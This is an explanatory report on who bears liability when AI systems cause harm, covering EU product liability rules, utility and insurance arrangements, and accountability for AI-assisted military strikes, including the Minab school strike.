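| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

A product sold without legally required logging falls under the rule on safety requirements. This gives manufacturers a good reason to keep proper records, since a missing log would help the claimant.

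The last presumption is the most useful in machine learning cases. The residents would not have to explain how the AI works, or why its design makes the case hard to prove. They would still need an expert to show that a defect was likely, which could be expensive. But the BDI's concern about abusive claims seems exaggerated, since claimants must meet these conditions and always prove the damage.

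National laws may make the process easier or harder. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties". Finland's draft also excludes the use of fines to enforce disclosure, according to Covington. A supplier that refuses to disclose its evidence would still face a presumption that its product was defective.

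### Which countries have adopted the directive?

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. At least four had adopted a law by early December. Hungary did so in December 2025, Lithuania in June 2026 and Croatia in July. Januschewsky reports that the German parliament passed its law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October.

The other countries' positions in the table, apart from Austria's, come from Reed Smith's summer survey and may have changed.

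| Latest known position | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| Early steps only | Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Austria finished consulting on its draft on 12 November, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. Northern Ireland must also implement the directive by 9 December, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* (2026).

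If a country misses the deadline, victims there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. They may be able to enforce it against a publicly owned utility, because EU law does not let a state benefit from its own delay. The residents could then have better rights against a city-owned electricity company than against the private firm that wrote its software.

### The AI Liability Directive

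In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI. It would also have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a company's breach of a duty of care caused the AI's output or its failure to produce one.

Businesses could have used these rules too. A factory suing the utility might have obtained records showing that nobody tested the update, and the court might have presumed that this carelessness led the AI to raise the voltage. The factory would still have needed a national law allowing claims for lost income.

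In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it did not expect governments and the European Parliament to agree on it. It formally did so later that year. Industry groups had argued that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive were enough, and that a third set of rules would add costs before anyone knew whether the first two worked.

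Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, called its withdrawal a strategic mistake. Supporters of the directive argued that without it, companies would face different fault rules in each country and victims who lacked access to the evidence would struggle to prove carelessness.

The withdrawal makes little difference to the injured residents, who do not have to prove fault under the Product Liability Directive. It matters more to the businesses that suffered $17 million of the losses. The disclosure rules would have been worth keeping for these businesses even if they won few cases, because a utility has more reason to run tests if it expects a court to read the records.

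### What utilities owe their customers

The businesses' claims depend mainly on national law and the utility's terms of service, which often protect it unless it was grossly negligent. In Germany, a local electricity grid operator that was only ordinarily negligent owes its customers nothing for purely financial losses and at most €5,000 each for property damage. These limits apply to claims based on fault, so they do not reduce what the residents can claim for a defective product.

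Limiting a utility's liability to its own customers can have the strange result that a business is compensated for spoiled food while an injured person is not compensated for a fall. In July 1977 most of New York City lost power for about 25 hours. A jury found the utility, Con Edison, grossly negligent and awarded a grocery chain compensation for spoiled food and lost business. Julius Strauss, a 77-year-old tenant, had fallen on a dark staircase in his building. New York's highest court rejected his claim against Con Edison in 1985 because his landlord, not Strauss, was the customer for electricity in the shared areas. The judges wanted to keep the company's liability within manageable bounds.

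Some regulators require utilities to pay customers a fixed amount after a long outage, as Britain's do for electricity and water. Customers don't have to sue to get the money, but it seldom matches their losses. If the fictional utility had to pay each of its 40,000 customers $100, it would owe $4 million. A payment of $100 might seem generous to a household but would cover almost none of a factory's $200,000 loss.

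Regulators can also impose penalties, though the money may not reach the people who lost power. In August 2019, lightning struck a British power line. A gas plant and the Hornsea One wind farm, whose automatic control system had become unstable, then unexpectedly lost much of their output, and more than a million customers lost power. The operators of the plant and wind farm each paid £4.5 million into a redress fund, and a grid company paid £1.5 million for reconnecting some customers too early. The total was about £10 per affected customer, but the fund did not pay customers directly.

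A regulator should also decide whether the utility may recover compensation and penalties through higher bills. If it may, customers end up paying for their own compensation and the utility's penalties.

### How contracts move the cost

The utility will try to recover money from the AI's supplier, but software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability, often at one year's fees, and may also exclude lost profits. Some contracts include an indemnity, a promise by one company to cover certain losses suffered by the other.

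Suppose the supplier charges $1 million a year and its liability to the utility is capped at that amount. The utility pays the residents $3 million, makes $4 million of fixed payments and recovers $1 million from the supplier. The utility's terms protect it from the businesses' other claims.

| Who bears the loss | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Customers, mostly businesses | $13 million | 65% |
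| Utility | $6 million | 30% |
| AI supplier | $1 million | 5% |

If the residents sued the supplier instead, the cap would not apply to them, and the supplier would have to pay the full $3 million. But an indemnity could require the utility to reimburse the supplier for everything above $1 million. The supplier would again bear only 5% of the loss, even though its update caused the accident.

A customer's losses can far exceed the liability cap in a supplier's contract. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled some 7,000 flights and put its losses at about $500 million. CrowdStrike said its contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let Delta continue with most of its lawsuit, including a claim of gross negligence, which could allow Delta to recover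 more than the cap.

Liability caps are sensible because a supplier earning $1 million a year from a utility could not accept the risk of a $20 million bill without charging far more, and such a bill might bankrupt a small firm. But the cap should be higher for mistakes that only the supplier can prevent, such as releasing an untested update. A utility could ask for a separate $10 million cap for those mistakes, backed by insurance, and keep the lower cap for everything else.

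### What insurers exclude and cover

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from some ordinary policies. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for several types of liability policy, including those that protect directors. It excludes claims arising from almost any use of AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

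Verisk's clauses may not apply to the grid. They target systems that create content or responses, such as text, images and code. An AI that sets a voltage produces a number, but an insurer might argue that this counts as a response. The utility should get the insurer's interpretation in writing before it switches the AI on.

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that covers losses when an AI performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up launched the same year, combines insurance with safety standards and audits. An insurer that tests a system before covering it can discourage bad deployments, though it may know less about power grids than the utility does.

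Older exclusions may be a bigger problem for infrastructure. Many cyber policies do not cover physical damage or the failure of a public utility, while many property policies exclude cyberattacks. Since 2023, Lloyd's has also required its insurers' standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously disrupt a country. If a water company suffered an attack like those in Minnesota in July 2026, which American intelligence agencies linked to Iran, each of its insurers could therefore expect another to pay.

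### A safeguard the utility would not buy

How losses are divided affects how much the utility spends on safety. Suppose it expects a $20 million accident like this one every two years on average, an expected loss of $10 million a year. An independent voltage limit with its own sensor would cost $3 million a year and cut the frequency to once every five years, reducing the expected loss to $4 million a year.

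| Share of losses the utility bears | Yearly saving to the utility | Cost of the safeguard | Does the utility gain by buying it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $6 million | $3 million | Yes, by $3 million |
| 50% | $3 million | $3 million | It breaks even |
| 30% | $1.8 million | $3 million | No, it loses $1.2 million |

A utility that bears 30% of the losses and considers only its own costs won't pay for the voltage safeguard, even though the safeguard would save all parties combined a net $3 million a year. The supplier has even less reason to pay, because it bears only 5% of the losses and would save just $300,000.

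A regulator could change the decision by penalizing the utility for each accident. Each accident costs the utility $6 million, so a penalty of more than $4 million would raise that cost above $10 million and make the safeguard worth buying. The regulator could also require the safeguard. That would work better if the utility could not pay the penalty or managers underestimated the risk, but the regulator would need to know which safeguard was worth the money.

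Insurance can weaken the incentive further if the premium stays the same when the utility buys the safeguard. If the insurer instead charged $1.8 million less for buying it, the utility would regain its original saving, but this would still not cover the safeguard's $3 million cost, because the insurer would not pay for the customers' losses either.

If the utility had to pay for every loss, electricity bills would rise and factories would have less reason to install generators. If the utility were less liable for ordinary outages than for those caused by an AI, it might also reject an AI that would prevent more outages than it caused. Full liability therefore makes more sense for injuries, which people cannot easily insure themselves against, than for every hour of lost trade.

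### Should one company pay, as with nuclear power?

Nuclear law divides the losses differently. Under the main international conventions, the company running a nuclear plant is liable for an accident even if it was not at fault. Its suppliers generally owe the victims nothing, and the company must carry insurance or another financial guarantee. In return, countries may limit how much the company has to pay.

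The United States achieves a similar result through insurance. Each large nuclear plant carries $500 million of cover. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute, which raises the total to about $16 billion.

Under such a system, the residents and businesses in the example could claim compensation from the utility without proving a defect or working out who wrote the software. The utility would know in advance the most it could owe, and several utilities could share the cost of a rare disaster. This would be much simpler than the present mixture of product law, service terms and contractual caps on liability.

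The limit is the main drawback. If the utility owed at most $10 million per accident, victims would lose half their compensation and the utility would only break even on the safeguard. Limits can also be far too low for a disaster. Japan does not limit a nuclear company's liability, but it required the Fukushima plant's owner to have only ¥120 billion of cover. Compensation has exceeded ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times as much, and the company could pay only with government support.

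Protecting suppliers from liability would be even less suitable for AI than for reactors. One company might run the same software at 100 utilities and could correct a defect in all of them at once, so it needs a strong reason to look for defects. The nuclear conventions let the company that pays for the harm recover money from a supplier if their contract allows it, but a powerful AI supplier could refuse such a clause. The EU's Product Liability Directive does not solve this problem at nuclear plants, because it excludes accidents that the conventions cover.

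It would also be harder to decide which accidents belong in the scheme. A release of radiation is usually easy to recognise, whereas storms, fallen trees and worn cables cause outages every day. If the special rules applied only when AI was responsible, customers would again have to argue about what the software did.

The most useful parts of the nuclear model are compulsory insurance and payment without proof of fault. A utility could owe full compensation for injuries and damage to homes after any failure of its automated controls, with a limit only on business losses. The utility should also have a right, which no contract can remove, to recover money from the AI's supplier. Otherwise, the supplier could keep releasing untested updates at little cost to itself.

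## Who answers for an unlawful or mistaken attack

A family can usually sue a company in its own country if a faulty voltage controller destroys its home, but it can rarely sue anyone if a foreign army destroys the home by mistake. The people who made that mistake may also have committed no crime.

International humanitarian law (IHL) prohibits aiming at civilians, launching attacks likely to harm them excessively compared with the expected military advantage, and attacking without feasible precautions. An attack that kills civilians can therefore be lawful, even when it results from a mistake. A mistaken attack can also be unlawful without being a war crime, because most war crimes require intent.

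In the earlier example, a commander sent a drone to attack mobile radar launchers within a ten-kilometre square. Suppose it mistakes a television van with a satellite dish for a launcher and kills four journalists, who are civilians under IHL.

### The state

Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The attack is easy to attribute to the state because the drone was its armed forces' equipment, and a state answers for what its armed forces do, even when soldiers exceed their orders.

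Breach is harder to prove. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. If the force never tested the drone on vans with dishes, it probably failed that duty. If it tested the drone well and checked the area for press vehicles, it could argue that its mistake was honest and reasonable. Lawyers disagree about whether such a mistake excuses a state. Automation complicates the argument because no human held a belief about this van. A court would have to ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the software.

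Even a clear breach may never reach a court. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) can hear a dispute between states only if both have consented in some form. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, and in 2018 it announced that it would end a treaty that Iran had used to bring earlier cases.

One of those cases involved another partly automated weapon, the Aegis combat system on the American cruiser USS Vincennes. In July 1988 the ship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Aegis had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. In 1996, more than seven years after the attack, the United States agreed to pay the families $300,000 for each Iranian victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each who had not. It did not admit liability.

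### The person who launched the weapon

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. The soldier who launched the drone meant to destroy a radar launcher, so a genuine mistake about the van would normally be a complete defence.

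Proving that the soldier was reckless would generally not be enough under the Rome Statute, which requires that a person meant to cause the harm or knew that it would happen in the ordinary course of events. ICC judges have interpreted this knowledge as near certainty. But the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that recklessness could be enough when it tried Stanislav Galić, a general whose troops shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo.

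| What the soldier knew | Mental state | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The drone would hit the van, and journalists were in it | Intent or knowledge | War crime |
| The software often confused dishes with radars, and press vans were nearby | Recklessness | War crime in some courts, probably not at the ICC |
| Nothing, because the soldier had skipped the safety briefing | Negligence | No war crime, but possibly a military offence |
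| Nothing, despite proper training and checks | No fault | No offence |

Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the ICC. American military courts can convict a soldier of dereliction of duty, which covers carelessness, so someone who skipped a required check could be punished without having committed a war crime.

Intent is also hard to judge when people approve a machine's suggestions in bulk. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes Lavender, an Israeli system that listed tens of thousands of people as potential targets early in the Gaza war. Staff often spent about 20 seconds on each name, and the system had a reported error rate of 10%. Someone who approves 100 such names should foresee about ten errors but doesn't know which names are wrong, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove that they intended to kill any particular civilian.

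### The commander

A commander who orders an unlawful attack can be guilty of it directly. Command responsibility covers failures to control other people. Under the Rome Statute, a prosecutor must show that:

- forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime
- the commander knew about it or, in the circumstances, should have known
- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable steps to prevent it, stop it or refer it for investigation
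- the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control those forces properly.

A drone is not a subordinate in this sense because it has no intent and so cannot commit the crime for which the commander would answer. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, concludes that the doctrine could never apply to the weapon's own acts. Even if courts ignored this problem, a commander might lack the technical knowledge to foresee a particular attack, or be unable to stop it if communications failed. Punishing the machine would also serve no purpose.

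The odd result is that if a soldier deliberately shot the four journalists, a colonel who should have known of the plan could be guilty of a war crime through negligence, but the same negligence would not be enough if a drone killed them.

Command responsibility still applies to the people who use the weapon. If a lieutenant launched the drone knowing that it would hit the van, and her colonel knew and did nothing, the colonel could be guilty. But if ten people each made a small mistake, there may have been no crime for the colonel to prevent. Legislators could partly close this gap by making it an offence for a commander to deploy a weapon recklessly, even if no subordinate committed a crime.

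### The developer

A developer can be guilty of assisting a war crime, but usually only if someone else commits one. The ICC also requires that the developer acted for the purpose of making the crime easier. Older courts accepted knowledge as enough. In 1946 a British military court convicted the businessman Bruno Tesch and his deputy of supplying poison gas for Nazi camps, because they knew what the gas was for.

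Few weapons engineers know anything comparable. They expect soldiers to use their code against lawful targets. As with self-driving cars, the strongest case would be against someone who hid failed tests.

### Why victims can rarely sue

A claim for compensation does not usually require proof of intent, but American law blocks most such claims against the military. Nobody can sue the US government without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act gives that consent for many careless acts, but with exceptions that Human Rights Watch considers almost insurmountable. The military keeps its immunity for combat in wartime, acts in foreign countries, and policy decisions, which would probably include the choice of weapon. A mistaken drone strike abroad could fall under all three exceptions.

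Contractors share much of this protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if:

- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
- the equipment met them
- the manufacturer warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The duty to warn matters for AI because a supplier that concealed a known weakness in its targeting software would lose this defence. But courts also protect contractors from many claims arising from combat. After the Vincennes disaster, relatives of victims sued the government and companies that had helped build the Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court ruled against the relatives.

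This protection has limits. In 2024 a jury ordered the contractor CACI to pay $42 million to three former detainees for its part in abuse at Iraq's Abu Ghraib prison, and CACI appealed. The Supreme Court has taken up *Hencely v. Fluor*, about a contractor accused of violating the military's instructions, and its ruling may make older cases less reliable for claimants.

Suing a state in another country's courts seldom helps. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Italian courts had to respect Germany's immunity even for atrocities its forces committed during the Second World War.

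Supporters of immunity say that juries should not second-guess decisions made in battle, and that a soldier who fears a lawsuit may hesitate. Both are good reasons to protect soldiers, but they do little to justify leaving victims with nothing, since a government could pay victims without a trial.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that even if legislators removed every immunity, nobody could fairly be held responsible for what some machines do. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they can control it and understand how it will behave. A machine that keeps learning may act on rules that no human wrote. Its makers and users could not predict what it would do, so blaming them would be unfair. He called this a responsibility gap.

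Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender. Its programmers may have warned that it would sometimes choose badly, the officer who sent it did not control its choice, and nobody can punish the machine because it cannot suffer. Sparrow believed that a war is just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

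Human Rights Watch argues that an autonomous weapon might do something that would be a crime if a human did it intentionally, yet leave prosecutors with nobody to convict. It says that paying victims without proof of fault would not solve this, because compensation neither condemns the wrong nor punishes anyone for it.

The argument is strongest when everyone has been careful. Suppose engineers tested the drone for years, officials reviewed it honestly and the commander stayed within every limit, but the drone still attacked the van for a reason nobody can explain. If a soldier had deliberately killed the journalists, their families could hope for a trial, but in this case officials could truthfully tell them that everyone had done their job.

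### Choosing an unpredictable weapon

Critics of the gap argument reply that a person can be blamed for choosing to deploy a weapon they cannot predict. Someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a crowd is to blame for the bite, even without knowing whom the dog will attack. The UN experts' December 2025 draft would prohibit deploying such a weapon, so an officer who sent Matthias's machine into a town could be held responsible for that decision.

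Suppose tests show that the drone attacks the wrong object once in every 1,000 engagements. A soldier who launches one attack takes a 0.1% risk, which few people would call reckless. But an official who approves 5,000 engagements should expect about five attacks on the wrong object, and has less than a 1% chance of avoiding them altogether. The official may have a good justification, for example that human pilots would have made ten such mistakes, but should have to give it.

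Under this reply, it is easier to find someone to explain the decision than someone to convict. The ICC would probably not treat expecting five errors somewhere as intent to kill these four journalists. The reply also depends on realistic tests. If the drone's error rate rises to one in 50 because the enemy starts using a new kind of truck, the official may have made an honest mistake.

Others reply that the state remains responsible even when no individual is guilty. In a 2016 article, the law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed "war torts", under which states would pay for serious injuries caused by autonomous weapons even if no one was proven to be at fault. This would probably help victims more than any change to criminal law. But it would be hard to enforce against a powerful state, which can refuse to go to court. The money would also come from the treasury, so the people who chose the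 weapon would pay nothing.

The gap argument is weakest in assuming that people normally answer for mistaken attacks. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, describes two American strikes in Afghanistan, neither of which involved a weapon that chose its own target. The first killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015, and the second killed ten civilians in 2021. The military disciplined 16 people after the first strike but brought no criminal charges, and it disciplined nobody after the second.

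The responsibility gap also narrows after the first failure. Once a drone has attacked a television van, a commander who uses it unchanged near other journalists knows the danger. Sparrow's example of an aircraft that makes deliberate choices for its own reasons also fits poorly with a drone that misreads the shape of the van's dish.

### Accountability in the UN experts' text

The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, listed responsibility and accountability among the agreed elements of a possible instrument when he presented the report, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The group's December 2025 draft shows what it had provisionally agreed on these subjects.

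| Provision in the December 2025 draft | Strength |
|---|---|
| States, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine | Stated as a fact |
| States ensure individual accountability, including through a responsible human chain of command | "Must" |
| States provide understandable controls, instructions and training | "Should" |
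| States prevent and suppress violations by people under their jurisdiction | "Must" |
| States have effective internal systems to investigate and report incidents that may violate IHL, and to respond to them | "Must" |

The final wording may differ. Austria complained that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had disappeared. 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) reported that the missing text included wording on human control and protection. Anyone relying on a provision should check it against the final report, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

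One dispute was about the word "human". The Lieber Institute reported that in March the United States rejected the phrase "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". On September 1, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty urged states to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". In a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said the final text referred to "control and human judgment", which suggests that her proposal was not adopted. Türkiye added that this wording set no new legal standard.

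Whether control must be human or can be automatic could affect who answers for an attack. If it can be automatic, a state could argue that a software limit was enough and that no human needed to be able to intervene. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control.

Even the December draft would do little for victims. It required only internal investigations, with no duty to publish the findings, bring in an outside investigator or pay compensation. It also covered only weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening, so it excluded software that helps people choose targets.

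### Two more years of drafting

On November 21 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave the experts until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument. Jurist reported that states will not decide whether to make it binding until the drafting is finished. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

The United States favours voluntary rules. It argues that IHL already requires human judgment where it matters, that fixed standards would handicap forces whose enemies ignore such standards, and that accountability stays with commanders, human operators and those who design or approve weapons. Russia also considers existing law sufficient. It told the conference's preparatory committee that human control is important but that each state should decide what form it takes.

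Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiations immediately. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) had called the experts' text a sufficient basis for negotiations, although the text did not reflect all the group's progress.

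All sides agree that a machine cannot answer for an attack. The American position is reasonable if the people it holds responsible have enough time and information to decide. It is much less convincing when someone has 20 seconds per target. A voluntary rule would also give a court little reason to look beyond the person's approval of the attack.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) reports more than 150 deaths, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, according to KEYT.

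A preliminary American inquiry found in March that the United States was at fault. The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base. The New York Times (2026) reported that officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had set the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The building had been fenced off from the base since sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to Defense One (2026).

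The most detailed account of the failures comes from a Bloomberg investigation citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review. Erfan (2026) summarises it in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter article. A 2018 satellite image of the site showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not linked to the main intelligence database. The Pentagon later cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, reducing the team at Central Command from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the site before the strike.

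The military was also working fast. It struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from the Maven Smart System, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). That is about one every 86 seconds.

| Claim about AI | Evidence |
|---|---|
| American forces used Maven in the campaign | Well established |
| Maven left less time to check targets | Likely. Officials say it cut hours of work to minutes, but no public log shows how long anyone spent on the school |
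| Staff expected Maven to flag the outdated intelligence, and it did not | Alleged by officials who spoke to Bloomberg |
| Maven chose the school without a human decision | No public evidence, and Pentagon policy requires humans to select targets |
| A fault in Maven caused the strike | Palantir, which makes it, says there is no evidence of this |

The newsletter's headline therefore goes too far, because the causes in the findings it reports include old intelligence and staff cuts as well as too much reliance on AI. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed human error and old data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reported that an intelligence error was the probable cause.

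Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it. After the strike, it added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. This suggests that such a check was possible earlier, but not that the company had a duty to provide it then. Some targeting experts think automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps could also catch these errors, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Additional AI designed to look for mistakes might have saved the school.

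### Who could answer for Minab?

The strongest legal case is against the United States for failing to take feasible precautions. The government could reply that its officers reasonably trusted their database. That might excuse the officers, because IHL judges individuals on the information reasonably available to them at the time. It is a much weaker excuse for the state, whose analyst had noticed the changes seven years earlier.

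No public evidence suggests that anyone meant to hit a school. Erfan reports that the UN considers the strike likely to meet the legal definition of a war crime. To convict an individual, prosecutors would probably have to show at least that someone knew the target list was unreliable and ordered the strike anyway. Without an underlying crime, command responsibility would not apply. A civil claim against Palantir would face the contractor defences and the question of what the company had promised to check.

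Responsibility at Minab is spread across several offices. People entered the data, left the correction in the wrong system, cut the staff and set the pace. Someone could explain each of those decisions, so this is not the responsibility gap that Matthias described.

So far, nobody has publicly answered for the Iran school strike. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame. Lawfare reported that the military then gave the inquiry to a general outside the chain of command of those involved. Central Command received the findings in April, and an official told KEYT that it needed more time because the failures went back years. In July lawmakers demanded the report (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September a Pentagon spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation.

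The Pentagon does not appear to have published the report or announced any punishment by early December. Egypt Independent mentions the firing of the Defense Intelligence Agency's director, Jeffrey Kruse, but that happened in 2025, before the strike.

### What a credible investigation would need

The general who led the inquiry was independent of Central Command, but the report went to Central Command, which kept it. A credible investigator would deliver the findings to someone with no stake in them. The investigator should not answer to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth either, because he ordered the staff cuts. Congress could set up a commission that can demand documents and question officials under oath, and set a date for it to publish its findings.

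| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| When did anyone last confirm that the site was military? | The target file, with every change dated |
| What did Maven show about the site? | The screens and any alerts, with the software version |
| Who approved the strike, and how long did they have? | The login and time for each approval |
| Why did the 2019 correction go no further? | Records from both databases and interviews with the analysts |
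| Would the missing specialists have caught the error? | Their earlier reviews of similar sites |

The investigator should also load the February 27 data into the same version of Maven, then add the analyst's correction and check whether Maven raises an alert. If it still doesn't, connecting the databases would not have been enough.

The investigator also needs to check other targets. If a random sample of 100 from the first 1,000 included five based on outdated information, about 50 of the 1,000 probably had the same problem. The Minab attack would then be evidence of a faulty process, and the commanders who set the pace would have more to explain than the officer who approved one target file.

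Survivors and relatives should be able to give evidence, by video if the war makes travel impossible. Outside researchers can help. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* describes how the group publicly recorded the names and ages of the dead. The public report could leave out intelligence sources while still giving the times, the decisions and the ranks of those involved. The investigator should send any evidence of a crime to independent prosecutors.

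### Paying the families

The government can pay families before it knows who was to blame. It only has to confirm that an American missile hit the school and identify who died or was injured there.

The amount would depend heavily on which precedent the US followed. After the 2015 strike in Afghanistan, the US military paid $6,000 for each death. At that rate, 150 deaths would cost $900,000. At the lower of the two Vincennes rates, they would cost $22.5 million, or roughly $45 million after inflation. Congress has authorised voluntary payments to civilians harmed by American forces, but when it set up the scheme in 2019 it allowed only $3 million a year. Spending a full year's allowance on Minab would provide about $20,000 per death.

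Congress should therefore approve a separate fund, which would also have to cover medical care for survivors. An independent panel could set the amounts and accept school registers and hospital records as proof. A UN commission set a precedent for simple rules after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, when it offered fixed payments for deaths and serious injuries, and more to people who could document larger losses. American sanctions restrict payments to Iran, so the Treasury would have to authorise them. A neutral bank could then pay the families directly.

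Families should not have to give up their right to the investigation's findings to receive compensation. They should also receive an apology in which the United States names the school and admits striking it. The Vincennes families' settlement included no such apology.
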